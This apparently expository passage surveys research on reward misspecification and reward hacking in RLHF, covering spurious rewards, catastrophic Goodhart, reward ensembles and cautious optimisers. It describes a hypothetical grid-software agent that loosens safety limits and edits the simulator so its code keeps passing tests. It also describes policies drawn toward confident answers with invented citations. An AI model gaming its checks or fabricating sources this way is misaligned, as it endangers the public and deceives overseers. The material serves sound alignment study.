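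Harmful reward errors come in two kinds. A bad response may score higher than the best one, which is the familiar route to reward hacking. Or a bad but common response may score high enough to delay the policy's improvement, though too low for the policy to settle on it in the end. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues against the common expectation that an imperfect automated reward is at worst harmless. In its experiments, training with uneven rewards caused models to refuse harmless or ambiguous requests.

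### How a low score on a decent answer can help

Surprisingly, some errors in the reward are beneficial. Suppose a policy gives the best answer 5% of the time, a mediocre answer 75% of the time and a bad answer 20% of the time. Their true utilities are 1, 0.8 and −1, the values Shang and colleagues use in their simulations. Training on the true utilities starts from an average of 0.45, so the best answer is 0.55 above average and the mediocre one 0.35 above. But because the mediocre answer is fifteen times as common, its logit rises at a rate of 0.26, compared with only 0.03 for the best answer. The best answer therefore loses probability even though it has the highest reward.

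Now suppose a proxy wrongly scores the mediocre answer −1, the same as the bad one. The average proxy reward is −0.9, and only the best answer scores above it. Computing both runs with exact gradients gives these approximate figures.

| Training time | Share of best answer, true reward | Average true utility, true reward | Share of best answer, wrong reward | Average true utility, wrong reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
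| 0 | 5% | 0.45 | 5% | 0.45 |
| 5 | 3% | 0.71 | 16% | 0.40 |
| 10 | 2.5% | 0.75 | 81% | 0.82 |
| 100 | 1.4% | 0.80 | 99.6% | 1.00 |

With the true reward, the policy first settles on the mediocre answer and takes more than 400 units of time to reach a 50% chance of giving the best answer. With the wrong reward, it takes about 8. Part of the difference comes from the gap between the best and mediocre scores, which is 2 points under the wrong reward and 0.2 under the true one. The rest comes from the time the policy spends on the mediocre answer before moving to the best one.

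The wrong reward does worse at first, though, because it moves the policy away from an acceptable answer before the policy has learned the best one. True utility dips and stays below that of the run with the true reward until about time 9. The true reward would therefore be better for a very short training run, and the wrong reward for a medium one. In an extremely long run the choice would make no difference, since both runs end at the best answer.

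Shang and colleagues prove that the difference in training time can be arbitrarily large if the initial policy gives the best answer rarely enough. The theory covers a single prompt, a policy whose logits are linear in fixed features, and exact gradients. Real training estimates gradients from samples, and a policy that never samples the best answer gets no signal from it. Shang and colleagues found similar trends in small simulations with sampled gradients.

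The assumption that responses share no features matters more. When the policy learns to give one answer, it usually becomes more likely to give similar ones. If the best and mediocre answers are alike, moving towards the mediocre answer also makes the best one more likely. Shang and colleagues prove that if the two are similar enough, the same error of scoring the mediocre answer low becomes harmful, because it can stop the policy from ever learning the best one. A wrong proof and a correct one may share most of their steps, so it's hard to tell in advance which case applies to a real task.

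They also tested the idea on Qwen3-1.7B, a small open language model. Each prompt came with two checkable constraints, such as starting the response with a verb. One reward gave half a point for each constraint the response met, and the other gave a point only for meeting both. When the model met one constraint much more often than the other before training, the half-point reward could lead it to learn only the easier one, while the stricter reward let it learn both. When the model initially met both about equally often, both rewards tended to work well. In some further runs, the half-point reward succeeded where the stricter one failed, so the results don't show that partial credit is worse in general.

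### Why an accurate reward can teach slowly

In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) identify a different cause of slow progress: low variance of the reward under the current policy. A reward model may rank every response correctly and yet give nearly the same score to all the responses that the policy is likely to produce. The policy gradient is then small, because every sampled response scores close to the average.

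The paper proves that the time needed for any given improvement is at least proportional to the variance to the power −1/3. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore raises this minimum time tenfold. Multiplying every reward by a constant also changes the variance, so the researchers put the rewards on a common scale before comparing them.

In an extreme case, a very inaccurate reward can train a policy much faster than a perfectly accurate one. With 1,000 possible responses, one reward ranks all of them correctly but gives nearly equal scores to those the policy is likely to produce. Another ranks at most 0.2% of pairs correctly but scores one good response far above the rest. Training can be arbitrarily slow with the first reward and fast with the second, provided the policy already produces the good response occasionally. The proof gives each response its own adjustable logit,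 so what the policy learns about one response does not carry over to similar ones.

Razin and colleagues then trained the small language model Pythia-2.8B, with the public reward model ArmoRM as the gold reward. They made five proxies by varying how many of the training comparisons came from the policy's own responses, and a sixth by flattening the gold reward so that it ranked responses the same way but gave them closer scores. The flattened reward was 100% accurate and had a variance of 0.11. The proxy trained entirely on the policy's own responses was 66% accurate on such responses and had a variance of 0.63.

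The flattened reward raised the gold score more slowly than the less accurate proxies. During the first couple of passes through the data, training on one proxy even raised the gold score more than training on the gold reward, whose variance was 0.26. After one pass, the increase in gold reward had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. These correlations come from a handful of rewards, one of which the researchers built to be accurate and slow, so the negative correlation doesn't mean that accuracy generally hurts.

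High variance is not enough either. In a second experiment, with public reward models, training on the one with the highest variance raised that model's score the most. But because the model was inaccurate, this didn't produce the highest gold reward. The best reward model also depended on which language model was being trained. A reward model that separates one policy's typical responses may give another policy's responses almost identical scores.

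### The accuracy paradox

An earlier experiment suggested that the most accurate reward model isn't always the best one to train on. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, trained three sizes of T5, an older family of language models, to write long answers to ambiguous factual questions. They took reward models for relevance, factuality and completeness at many stages of training, with accuracies between 44% and 77%, and ran PPO against each. They interrupted a run if the policy's KL divergence from the reference grew too large. For all three qualities, the best policies came from reward models of moderate accuracy.

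The paper suggests that highly accurate reward models cause overfitting, but the experiment doesn't isolate this effect. Low variance explains only part of the pattern, because the most successful reward models gave more variable scores than the most accurate ones for relevance and completeness, but less variable scores for factuality.

The evaluation is a bigger weakness. Chen and colleagues judged the policies with three other reward models, whose accuracies were 70%, 78% and 71%, at most about a percentage point higher than those of the most accurate reward models under test. A policy could therefore look better because the evaluators' mistakes favoured its answers. The study used one dataset and one reward model architecture, and no human compared the answers. It warns against choosing a reward model by accuracy alone, but it doesn't show that people prefer answers from a policy trained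 with a less accurate one.

### Can engineers tell which errors are harmless?

To make use of harmless errors, an engineer would have to recognise them before training. Shang and colleagues propose a measure called harm-aware accuracy. Ordinary accuracy counts a mistake whenever the reward model scores the rejected response above the preferred one. Harm-aware accuracy does not count the mistake if the rejected response scores below the policy's average. For example, if the average is 0 and the reward model gives −2 to the rejected response and −3 to the preferred one, training will discourage both, so ranking them in the wrong order probably does little harm.

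The experiments testing this used four language models of between 1 and 3 billion parameters, each trained separately on 13 reward models, again with ArmoRM as the gold reward. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the increase in gold reward better than ordinary accuracy did, and choosing the reward model that scored highest on it usually lost less of the available improvement than choosing by ordinary accuracy. But the correlation between harm-aware accuracy and the increase stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some settings. Giving less weight to responses the policy rarely produces, as the theory recommends, did not help consistently. Measuring accuracy on a standard benchmark instead of the training prompts made the predictions much worse.

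The theory explains why some errors are harmless but offers little help in finding them, partly because comparisons show which response people prefer but not whether that response is excellent or mediocre. Giving the preferred response a low score could therefore be a helpful error or a serious one.

### Improvement from random rewards

Some models improve even when the reward is unrelated to the quality of their responses. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models on mathematics problems with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a policy gradient method that scores each response relative to others for the same prompt. They replaced the usual reward, which is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one, with several others, including a coin flip. None of these rewards came from human preferences, so the experiment tests the optimiser more than it tests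 RLHF.

The table gives results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which initially solved 49.4% of MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems.

| Reward of 1 for | Gain on MATH-500 (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin flip | 21.4 |
| Putting an answer in the required box | 13.8 |

These gains mostly disappeared in other model families. Llama and OLMo models barely improved or got worse under the random and incorrect rewards. Even for Qwen, the correct reward had a clear advantage on the 2025 AIME competition problems, which were written after the models' training data ended. The other rewards changed the score on these problems by between −0.4 and 4.5 points.

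A coin flip gives every response the same expected reward. The exact solution of the RLHF objective is then the reference policy at every λ, so the 21.4 points must come from a side effect of the training method, not from optimising the reward well. In their 2026 revision, Shao and colleagues point to clipping, a rule that limits how far an update can change the probability of a token (a word or part of one). Suppose the limit is 20% in either direction. A token with probability 0.9 can never reach the upper limit of 1.08, so clipping never stops an upward push, but it does stop downward pushes at 0.72. Random rewards push both ways equally often, so tokens that were already likely gradually become more likely.

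In Qwen2.5-Math, one habit this strengthens is working through a problem in Python code without running it. The model did this in 65% of its answers before training and in over 90% afterwards. Its initial accuracy was 60.9% with code and 28.0% without. Using code more often can't explain the whole gain, because if those two accuracies had stayed the same, using code in every answer would have raised the score by 11.5 points to 60.9%, just over half the gain from the coin flip.

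Fixing untidy output may account for some of the rest. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) found that up to about 20% of this model's MATH-500 responses contained repetition before training, compared with about 2% for a small Llama model. In the same paper, putting one worked example in the prompt raised the score from 51.0% to 75.4% without any training, more than the roughly 71% that Shao and colleagues reached with random rewards. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up post by the *Spurious Rewards* team, reports a 19.4% improvement from an irrelevant prompt. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu object that claims of better reasoning should at least beat what a few examples in the prompt can achieve without training.

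Others have reproduced the effect but disagree about its cause. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) again finds gains for Qwen2.5-Math-7B but not for Llama, and attributes them largely to the model adjusting to the prompt format and recalling benchmark problems seen in earlier training. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) tries to locate the layers that activate memorised answers. However, it counts a question as already memorised if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, which assumes much of what the paper is trying to explain.

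Memorisation is unlikely to be the only cause. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) used training data believed to be new to Qwen2.5-Math, and concludes that random rewards with clipping mainly change how spread out the policy's responses are. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that spurious rewards also helped a Llama model on Operation and Counterfactual tasks, although that model almost never reasons in code. In these cases, the model could already do the task, and training made it do so more reliably. The ICML 2026 version of *Spurious Rewards* says that gains from random rewards do not reflect genuine improvements in capability, and recommends using such rewards as a control in future experiments.

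### A faster route or a better destination?

In the three-answer example, an exact optimiser with the true reward would not get stuck on the mediocre answer, because exponential reweighting never lowers the share of the highest-scoring answer. The wrong reward still makes the best answer as common as the mediocre one with less optimisation pressure, at λ = 1.35 compared with 13.5 for the true reward. But reweighting by the true reward gives the most true utility for a given KL divergence. Razin and colleagues saw something similar in practice, where more accurate reward models typically reached a given gold reward with less KL divergence.

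In the example, an error in the reward makes up for a weak optimiser, rather than the optimiser making up for a bad reward. Better optimisation would remove the inaccurate reward's advantage. Best-of-n does not have this weakness, and Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward is always optimal for it.

The path training takes can sometimes change where it ends. Shang and colleagues construct a case in which the best and mediocre answers have opposing features, so that learning one suppresses the other. Training on the true reward never gets above the mediocre answer's utility, however long it runs. If a proxy scores the mediocre answer as low as the bad one, only the best answer ever scores above average, and in their three-answer version the policy converges on it. The wrong reward therefore produces a permanently better policy, but it still ranks the best answer first,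 so its optimum is the same as the true reward's.

None of these papers shows a better optimum under a reward that ranks the best responses wrongly. In the extreme case from Razin and colleagues, the inaccurate reward favours a single response, which only has to beat the policy's starting average by a chosen amount. If that response isn't the best one, training quickly reaches that improvement and then can't improve the policy further. In their experiments, when they optimised trained proxies, the gold reward could fall, and it levelled off sooner than when they optimised it directly. Chen and colleagues cut off runs that moved too far from the reference, so they did not measure the results of strong optimisation.

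The closest example is the reward for wrong answers in *Spurious Rewards*, which ranks wrong answers above right ones. A model that fully optimised this reward would always give the chosen wrong answer on the training problems. The model's accuracy rose over 300 training steps because it had not reached that point.

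## Can a more cautious optimiser make a wrong reward safe?

Stopping optimisation early can keep a policy away from its reward's worst errors. Several methods build similar restraint into the optimiser by penalising rare responses, discounting scores that look unreliable, or guarding against the worst reward compatible with the learned one. How well they work depends on how the reward's errors are distributed, and above all on whether they are related to true utility.

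### When the error is independent noise

Write the proxy reward as r = U + X, where U is true utility and X is the error. The easiest case is the one that came up with Gao's curves, where U and X are independent and normally distributed across the reference policy's responses, and a fixed share of every proxy gain is real:

Var(U) / (Var(U) + Var(X)).

With normal variables, the expected value of U given r is a straight line with slope Cov(U, r) / Var(r), and independence makes Cov(U, r) equal to Var(U).

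Exponential reweighting leaves this covariance unchanged at every λ, so J(λ) keeps rising as λ increases. After K nats of KL divergence, average utility has risen by ρ × s × √(2K), where s is the standard deviation of utility and ρ is the correlation between utility and the proxy. A correct reward would have raised it by s × √(2K). If the two variances are equal, ρ is 0.71, so the proxy always produces 71% of the gain from a correct reward at the same KL divergence, and needs twice the KL divergence to match that gain. With this kind of error, the proxy fails the stronger standard of success at every λ, but optimising it can still reach any level of utility if enough KL divergence is allowed.

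In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) extend the result beyond normal distributions. They conclude that weakening the KL penalty raises average utility without limit if utility has no upper limit and the error is independent of utility and light-tailed, meaning that extreme errors become rare at least exponentially fast.

Exponential reweighting multiplies a response's probability by exp(λU) × exp(λX), where U is the true utility and X is the error in the learned reward. If U and X are independent, the second factor cancels when we compute average utility, so at any given λ the policy has the same average utility as one trained on the true utility. The error increases the KL divergence but doesn't lower average utility.

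The tails need to be somewhat lighter than the theorem suggests. Suppose utility exceeds t with probability exp(−2t) and the error exceeds t with probability exp(−t). Both are light-tailed by the usual definition, but as λ approaches 1, the average error grows without limit while average utility rises only from 0.5 to 1. The theorem's conclusion holds when the tails fall faster than every exponential, as those of a normal distribution do.

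### When huge errors are not rare enough

The KL penalty fails when the reward's error is heavy-tailed. Suppose the chance that a response's reward exceeds t is 1/t³, for t above 1. Rewards above 1,000 then have a probability of one in a billion. If the policy learns to produce them 1% of the time, the average reward rises by about 15, with a KL divergence of 0.15 nats. If it instead produces rewards above a million once in 100,000 responses, the average reward rises by about the same amount, with a KL divergence of only 0.0003 nats. With an exponential tail, where the chance of exceeding t is exp(−t), producing rewards above 1,000 in 1% of responses would require a KL divergence of almost 10 nats.

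Kwa and colleagues prove that for any heavy-tailed reward with a finite mean, some policy can exceed any target reward within any KL budget, however small. If the extreme rewards come from the error and utility is light-tailed, average utility hardly changes, because a tiny KL divergence can't change the average of a light-tailed quantity much. They call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. "Catastrophic" here means that utility ends up no higher than under the reference policy.

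The theorem shows that such policies exist, but training may not find them. With an ordinary KL penalty, Kwa and his co-authors think it more likely that the reward and the KL divergence would both keep growing, so utility could also rise. They are more pessimistic about the common practice of holding the KL divergence at a fixed target, because making the rare hacks more extreme is then the easiest way to gain reward.

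Replacing the KL penalty with a reward cut-off doesn't help. If the optimiser keeps only responses whose reward exceeds a threshold, and the reward's error is independent of utility and has a sufficiently heavier tail, average utility returns to its starting level as the threshold rises. This happens because an extremely high reward almost certainly comes from an extremely large error, which is unrelated to the response's utility.

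To test whether real reward models produce heavy-tailed scores, the researchers scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one built on Pythia-1.4B. They also used Starling to score 16,000 texts sampled from Llama 7B-chat. The Pythia model's scores and Starling's scores on Llama's text looked roughly normally distributed. Starling's scores on random tokens were harder to classify because they included one outlier that could have indicated a heavy tail.

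Random sampling rarely finds extreme rewards, so they also searched for high-scoring sequences with a method designed for finding jailbreaks. The best one scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for Llama's text, but Llama's log-probability of producing it was about −1,340. Using it in 1% of responses would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. The search covered a tiny fraction of possible texts, and light-tailed rewards only suggest that the errors are light-tailed too. Still, heavy tails don't seem to be the main problem with these two models.

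### When the error depends on the response

If reward models have light tails, and light-tailed independent errors are harmless, the decline that Gao and colleagues measured needs another explanation. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely one is that the errors are not independent of utility. Optimising for large errors may lead a policy to responses with features that people dislike.

A misspecified representation produces this dependence almost automatically. Suppose true utility is the sum of two qualities, U = a + b, and the reward model can only represent the first, so r = a. The error is then X = −b. It is large and positive exactly when the missing quality is poor, so it can't be independent of utility. The covariance that decides whether optimisation helps is

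Cov(U, r) = Var(a) + Cov(a, b).

If the two qualities are unrelated, as with the robot that was rewarded only for the attic, optimising a still raises utility. If they compete strongly enough to make this sum negative, optimising a lowers utility, even though no error is extreme.

It isn't enough for the errors to average out to zero at each level of utility. In an example from the same paper, utility follows a standard normal distribution. The reward is exactly right for responses with utility below −1 or above 1. For mediocre responses in between, it adds a normal error with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. Suppose the optimiser keeps only responses above a reward threshold. Average utility reaches about 0.74 at a threshold of 1, then falls to about 0.31 at 3.5, because most responses that pass are now mediocre ones with lucky errors. As the threshold rises further, average utility creeps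 back up but never gets above 1, whereas with a correct reward it would always exceed the threshold. (The paper gives the limit as 0. It is in fact 1, because the best of the mediocre responses need the least luck.)

### Asking several reward models

Many engineers try to detect unreliable scores by training several reward models on the same comparisons. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) studies this approach. The optimiser can use the models' average score, their lowest score, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement. Suppose three models score three answers to a question about medicine.

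| Answer | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and hedged | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Repetitive nonsense | 4.0 | −2.0 | 1.6 | 1.2 | −2.0 |
| Confident, with invented citations | 2.0 | 2.1 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 1.9 |

An optimiser that used only the first model would choose the nonsense. The ensemble prevents this because the data contained no comparisons involving such text, so the models extrapolate to it differently. But the raters never checked citations, so all three models learned to reward them. The answer with invented citations has the highest average score, the highest minimum score and the least disagreement between models.

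In general, each ensemble member's score is U + B + N, where U is true utility, B is an error that all members share, and N is the member's own error. Averaging m members divides the variance of N by m but doesn't change B. If U, B and N are independent and normal with a variance of 1, a third of any gain in a single model's score is real utility, on average. Averaging five models raises that share to 45%, and adding more models can't raise it above 50%. Disagreement between members reflects only N, so penalising it doesn't correct for B.

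As comparisons accumulate, N shrinks and the ensemble members converge on the same best fit, so their average, minimum and penalised score all become the same misspecified reward. For example, when preferences form the cycle described earlier, every member ends up giving the three answers equal rewards. Ensembles therefore address estimation error and some distribution shift, but they add information about preferences only if their members have different inputs or labels. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) concludes in its subtitle that "reward model ensembles mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking."

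Recent comparisons are less favourable still. In *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026) trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on prompts from HH-RLHF. Their proxy was a small reward model that agreed with a larger gold reward model on 85.7% of pairs. Averaged over five seeds, ordinary GRPO with no remedy raised the gold reward by 1.27 at its peak. An averaged ensemble raised it by only 0.94, and an ensemble with a disagreement penalty by only 1.00.

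Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, try to remove shared errors by changing the reward model itself. They build each reward from a small number of non-negative factors and treat both the factors and their weights as uncertain. Training favours explanations that use few factors, which is meant to discourage the model from relying on incidental features such as length. An ensemble only measures disagreement, whereas this method adds an assumption about how preferences are structured. But the labels are the same, so invented citations that the raters rewarded could survive as a factor. The model also still gives each response one number and predicts choices with Bradley–Terry, so it could not represent cyclic preferences.

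### Making rare responses expensive

KL divergence charges surprisingly little for making a very rare response fairly common. Raising a one-in-a-million response to 1% of the policy's output costs 0.08 nats, less than twice the cost of raising a response from 10% to 20%. The chi-squared divergence charges much more. It is the average, over the reference policy's responses, of

(π(y) / π₀(y) − 1)².

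On this measure, the first change scores 100 and the second 0.11. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) apply a chi-squared penalty to direct alignment in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*.

The chi-squared divergence between a policy and the reference policy limits how much the policy can raise the reward's average error, even without independence. If the error has standard deviation s under the reference policy, the increase is at most s × √χ². This follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality and holds for heavy-tailed errors too, as long as s is finite. The policy that gained 15 points of reward with a KL divergence of only 0.0003 nats has a √χ² of about 10,000, so a chi-squared penalty would rule it out.

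The penalty also changes how the policy moves. If the optimiser maximises average r − (β/2) × χ², the solution for a single prompt is

π(y) = π₀(y) × (1 + (r(y) − r̄) / β),

where r̄ is the reference policy's average reward, provided that no probability comes out negative. The reweighting is now linear in the reward instead of exponential. Average true utility under this policy is J(0) + Cov(U, r) / β, with the covariance taken under the reference policy. So if the proxy correlates positively with utility at the start, reducing β keeps raising utility until some response's probability reaches zero.

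This makes a big difference in the earlier three-response example, where the reward ranks C, the rarest and worst answer, above B, the best one. True utility starts at 0.08. With a KL penalty it peaks at 0.144, achieving 7% of the possible improvement, while with a chi-squared penalty it reaches 0.64 at β = 0.11, achieving 60%. At that point the policy gives B 82% of the time, C 18%, and never A. Weakening the penalty further shifts probability from B to C, and by β = 0.01 the policy always gives C.

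The gain requires no new comparisons, so choosing a better optimiser can reduce the harm from a misspecified reward. But the gain depends on how the reward correlates with true utility, which can't be determined from the reward alone. If the true utilities are reversed, as in the earlier variant, the correlation is −0.58 instead of +0.58, and the same optimiser lowers true utility from −0.08 to −0.64.

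Laidlaw and colleagues make this correlation an explicit input. They assume that it has some positive value ρ under the reference policy, and subtract a multiple of √χ² from the proxy reward. The lower the correlation, the larger the multiple. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, go further and optimise against the worst of all true rewards with that correlation. Let a be the policy's average proxy reward, rescaled so that the proxy has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy. They prove that the true reward improves on the reference policy's by at least

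ρ × a − √(1 − ρ²) × √(χ² − a²),

measured in standard deviations of the true reward. The quantity χ² − a² is the part of the policy's movement that the rise in proxy reward doesn't account for, and it is the only part that the formula penalises. In the three-response example with ρ = 0.58, maximising this bound gives the same policy as before, with B at 82% and C at 18%.

The guarantee doesn't cover responses that the reference policy never produces, since the assumed correlation places no limit on how bad those could be. It also fails if the real correlation is lower than the assumed one. The researchers acknowledge that there is no principled way to choose ρ. They tried several values in each of five test environments and kept the one with the best worst-case result. The chosen values ranged from 0.3 for a traffic simulation to 0.9 for controlling blood glucose. For RLHF, where a 70-million-parameter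 proxy stood in for an 8-billion-parameter true reward model, they chose 0.4.

With five seeds per environment, their method achieved better worst-case rewards than Laidlaw's and remained competitive on the true reward. The first result is unsurprising, since the method optimises the worst case. In the RLHF environment, a reward ensemble improved only slightly on the reference policy. Part of the advantage over Laidlaw's original method came from better estimates of how far the policy had moved. Both methods train a classifier to estimate the ratio π/π₀, and training that classifier for longer also made Laidlaw's method more robust.

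An engineer could estimate ρ by having people carefully rate the quality of a sample of reference responses. Those ratings would be new information about preferences, and the estimate would determine how much weight the optimiser gives the reward. But a single number can't show which responses the reward gets wrong. In the example, the optimiser still gives the worst answer 18% of the time.

### Guarding against regret

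Preparing for the worst possible reward can make an optimiser too cautious. Wang and colleagues argue that it should instead minimise its worst-case regret, where regret is the gap between the chosen policy's true utility and that of the best policy for the same true reward. If every policy would do badly under some reward, that reward is no reason to give up improvements under other rewards.

Their method assumes that, for each prompt, the true rewards differ from the learned ones by a total of at most δ, summed over all possible responses. Under this assumption, guarding against the worst-case reward amounts to maximising

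average r − δ × (probability of the most likely response),

which spreads probability out whatever the proxy says about the order. Guarding against the worst-case regret has a different solution. Each response other than the highest-scoring one gets probability (r(y) − t) / δ if its reward exceeds a threshold t, and zero otherwise. The highest-scoring response gets whatever is left. As δ grows, the threshold falls, more responses get a share, and the policy approaches a uniform distribution.

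This solution always gives the most probability to the response with the highest proxy reward, which helps when the proxy's ranking is right. Wang and his co-authors prove that if the true reward ranks all the responses as the proxy does, guarding against regret never does worse than guarding against low reward. When the ranking is wrong, it can do worse. With the rewards of 0, 1 and 2 from the example and δ = 2, guarding against regret gives B 25% of the time and C 75%, for an average true utility of −0.5. Guarding against low reward gives B and C half the time each, for an average of 0. Both solutions give C much more probability than the chi-squared policy did because neither takes account of the reference policy.

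In training, the rule becomes a bonus added to the proxy reward. The bonus is largest for sampled responses that score well but that the policy rarely gives. The rest of GRPO is unchanged, and there is no KL penalty. δ grows as the policy moves away from its starting point, on the assumption that the proxy's errors grow too. The table shows how far each method's highest gold reward exceeds the initial policy's.

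| Method | Peak gold reward | Proxy reward at that point | KL divergence at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case regret | 1.43 | 2.53 | 32.5 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 2.80 | 38.8 |
| PPO | 1.20 | 2.35 | 27.2 |
| Ensemble, disagreement penalty | 1.00 | 2.66 | 36.2 |
| Ensemble, average | 0.94 | 2.55 | 33.3 |
| Worst-case reward | 0.79 | 2.55 | 33.3 |

The regret method beat GRPO by 13%, while the method that guarded against the worst-case reward finished last of the six. A simpler version of the regret method, which gave its whole bonus to one sampled response, scored only 1.17, below both GRPO and PPO. Every method could still get worse after moving too far from the initial policy, so someone had to stop the regret method at the right time too.

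Some of the method's success may come from outside information. To set the initial δ, the researchers scored responses to a small pilot set of prompts with both the proxy and the gold reward model and measured how much the scores differed. They also tuned the other settings on held-out prompts scored by a stronger reward model. They never used gold scores to update the policy directly, and the method that guarded against the worst-case reward had the same information about δ, so the pilot scores can't explain why the two methods performed differently. But the method's caution still depends on a measurement of the target reward. The test covers just one small policy and, like other experiments with a gold reward, leaves out disagreement and cyclic preferences.

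### How much would a safe reward have to specify?

These methods limit the damage from an imperfect reward. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives a lower bound, in bits, on how good a reward must be for an optimiser to need no caution. The bound applies to an agent that knows its environment thoroughly and fully maximises a fixed reward that depends only on outcomes.

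One of the paper's examples is a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. Its reward depends on the number of outages and on whether the code passes periodic simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, triggered when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit, so the agent loosens the limits. It then edits the simulator to keep passing the tests, leaving the grid at risk of a catastrophic blackout. A random or incompetent agent would do little harm, because it would struggle to get any code change accepted. Engineers could fix this flaw once they noticed it, but the paper argues that there are too many possible flaws to exclude in advance.

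The bound compares two baselines. An agent that acts without any knowledge of the environment or the reward leaves things roughly as they are. An agent that skilfully maximises an arbitrary reward is likely to do much worse, because it rearranges the world for no good purpose. Marklund and his co-authors call a result catastrophic if its value is below a threshold T that lies between the two. For the agent to reach T on average, the reward must contain at least

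(1/p) × [T log₂(T/v) + (1 − T) log₂((1 − T)/(1 − v))]

bits of information about what people want. Here v is roughly the value of maximising an arbitrary reward. The number p is the chance that a capable agent could bring about a given outcome if it tried, averaged over the environments it might face, for whichever outcome is easiest to bring about. The bracket reflects how hard it is to pick out one acceptable outcome. The factor 1/p appears because that outcome may turn out to be impossible, so the reward has to identify many alternatives.

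If T is 0.5, v is 0.01 and p is one in a million, the reward needs at least 2.3 million bits. A comparison between two responses provides at most one bit, so this would take at least 2.3 million comparisons, a large but conceivable number. Marklund and colleagues believe the real requirement is far larger. They suggest that describing one acceptable future for a coding agent might take terabytes, and that the reward might need to cover millions or billions of such futures.

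The result depends heavily on the assumption that the value of each outcome is independent of the others, so that learning about one reveals nothing about the rest. Aouad and colleagues made a similar assumption about responses, and it is just as unrealistic here, because people who object to one blackout will object to most others. The paper therefore also considers groups of outcomes with equal value, where p becomes the chance of reaching some outcome in a group. It argues that p could remain tiny if the outcomes in a group are all possible or all impossible together. That may hold for narrow groups of near-identical outcomes. But a capable agent could nearly always reach some outcome in a broad group such as "the grid keeps running safely", so p would be close to 1 and the bound would shrink to a couple of bits. The theorem's warning therefore applies to values that don't generalise,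 and how well human values generalise is an empirical question.

A second theorem, which the paper calls Goldilocks' Law, supports limiting the agent's capability. However few bits the designers can communicate, some reward within that limit makes the agent do better than an uninformed one, if the optimisation pressure is low enough. The setup is the same exponential reweighting with a KL penalty that RLHF uses. The proof requires only that some of the equally promising uninformed policies turn out better than others. It shows that a suitable reward and λ exist, but not how to find them. Limiting the agent also gives up the results that made a more capable agent attractive.

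It is unclear how far this applies to a chatbot after RLHF. Engineers usually stop training early and freeze the model, and the frozen model doesn't explicitly maximise anything while people use it. Marklund and his co-authors list the safety of such systems as an open problem. They propose that an agent might avoid catastrophe without restricted capability if it keeps learning what people want while it works, from feedback on its actions and by asking about outcomes it is unsure of. Their bound doesn't cover such an agent, because it assumes that the designers fix the reward before the agent learns about its environment.

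## What happens when people, not a stand-in reward, judge the result?

Most of the experiments so far used a larger reward model in place of people, so they can't show what happens when people approve of wrong answers. In that case, people could keep approving of a policy's answers while true utility stayed flat or fell. Detecting this requires human ratings and an independent check of correctness, and few studies have both.

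### Summaries rated by people

In an early case, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), OpenAI used RLHF to train language models to summarise Reddit posts. Moderate optimisation worked well. People preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter policy to those written by the posts' authors 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times the size that had only supervised training.

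The researchers then trained a range of policies against an early version of the reward model, varying the strength of the KL penalty, and asked labellers to compare each policy's summaries with the reference summaries. Ratings rose under light optimisation, but under stronger optimisation they fell below what the reward model predicted. Eventually the reward was negatively correlated with the labellers' preferences.

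This experiment varied optimisation pressure directly. Its judges came from the same workforce that supplied the training comparisons, so a gap between the labels and true utility can't explain the decline. Stiennon and colleagues point instead to the reward model's limited capacity and the small amount of data, which covered a narrow range of summaries. Doubling the data raised accuracy on held-out comparisons by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the size of the reward model raised it by about 1.8.

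The same paper also tested ROUGE, which scores a summary by how much of its wording matches a reference summary. ROUGE is a fixed formula, so it has no estimation error that more data could reduce. As n increased in best-of-n sampling, summaries chosen using ROUGE peaked in quality sooner, and at a much lower level, than those chosen using the learned rewards. On pairs of summaries from a policy trained with human feedback, ROUGE agreed with labellers about 50% of the time, no better than chance, while the learned rewards agreed 62% of the time.

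Labels can also be at fault, as they were in an earlier summarisation project that Stiennon and colleagues describe. Its labellers favoured summaries that copied from the original text, and its policy copied heavily. The labellers rated the results highly, but the researchers thought them fairly poor. To improve the feedback for the new project, OpenAI gave labellers detailed instructions, answered their questions and tracked how often their choices matched the researchers' own. Labellers then agreed with researchers 77% of the time, slightly more often than the researchers agreed with each other.

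### Approval without correctness

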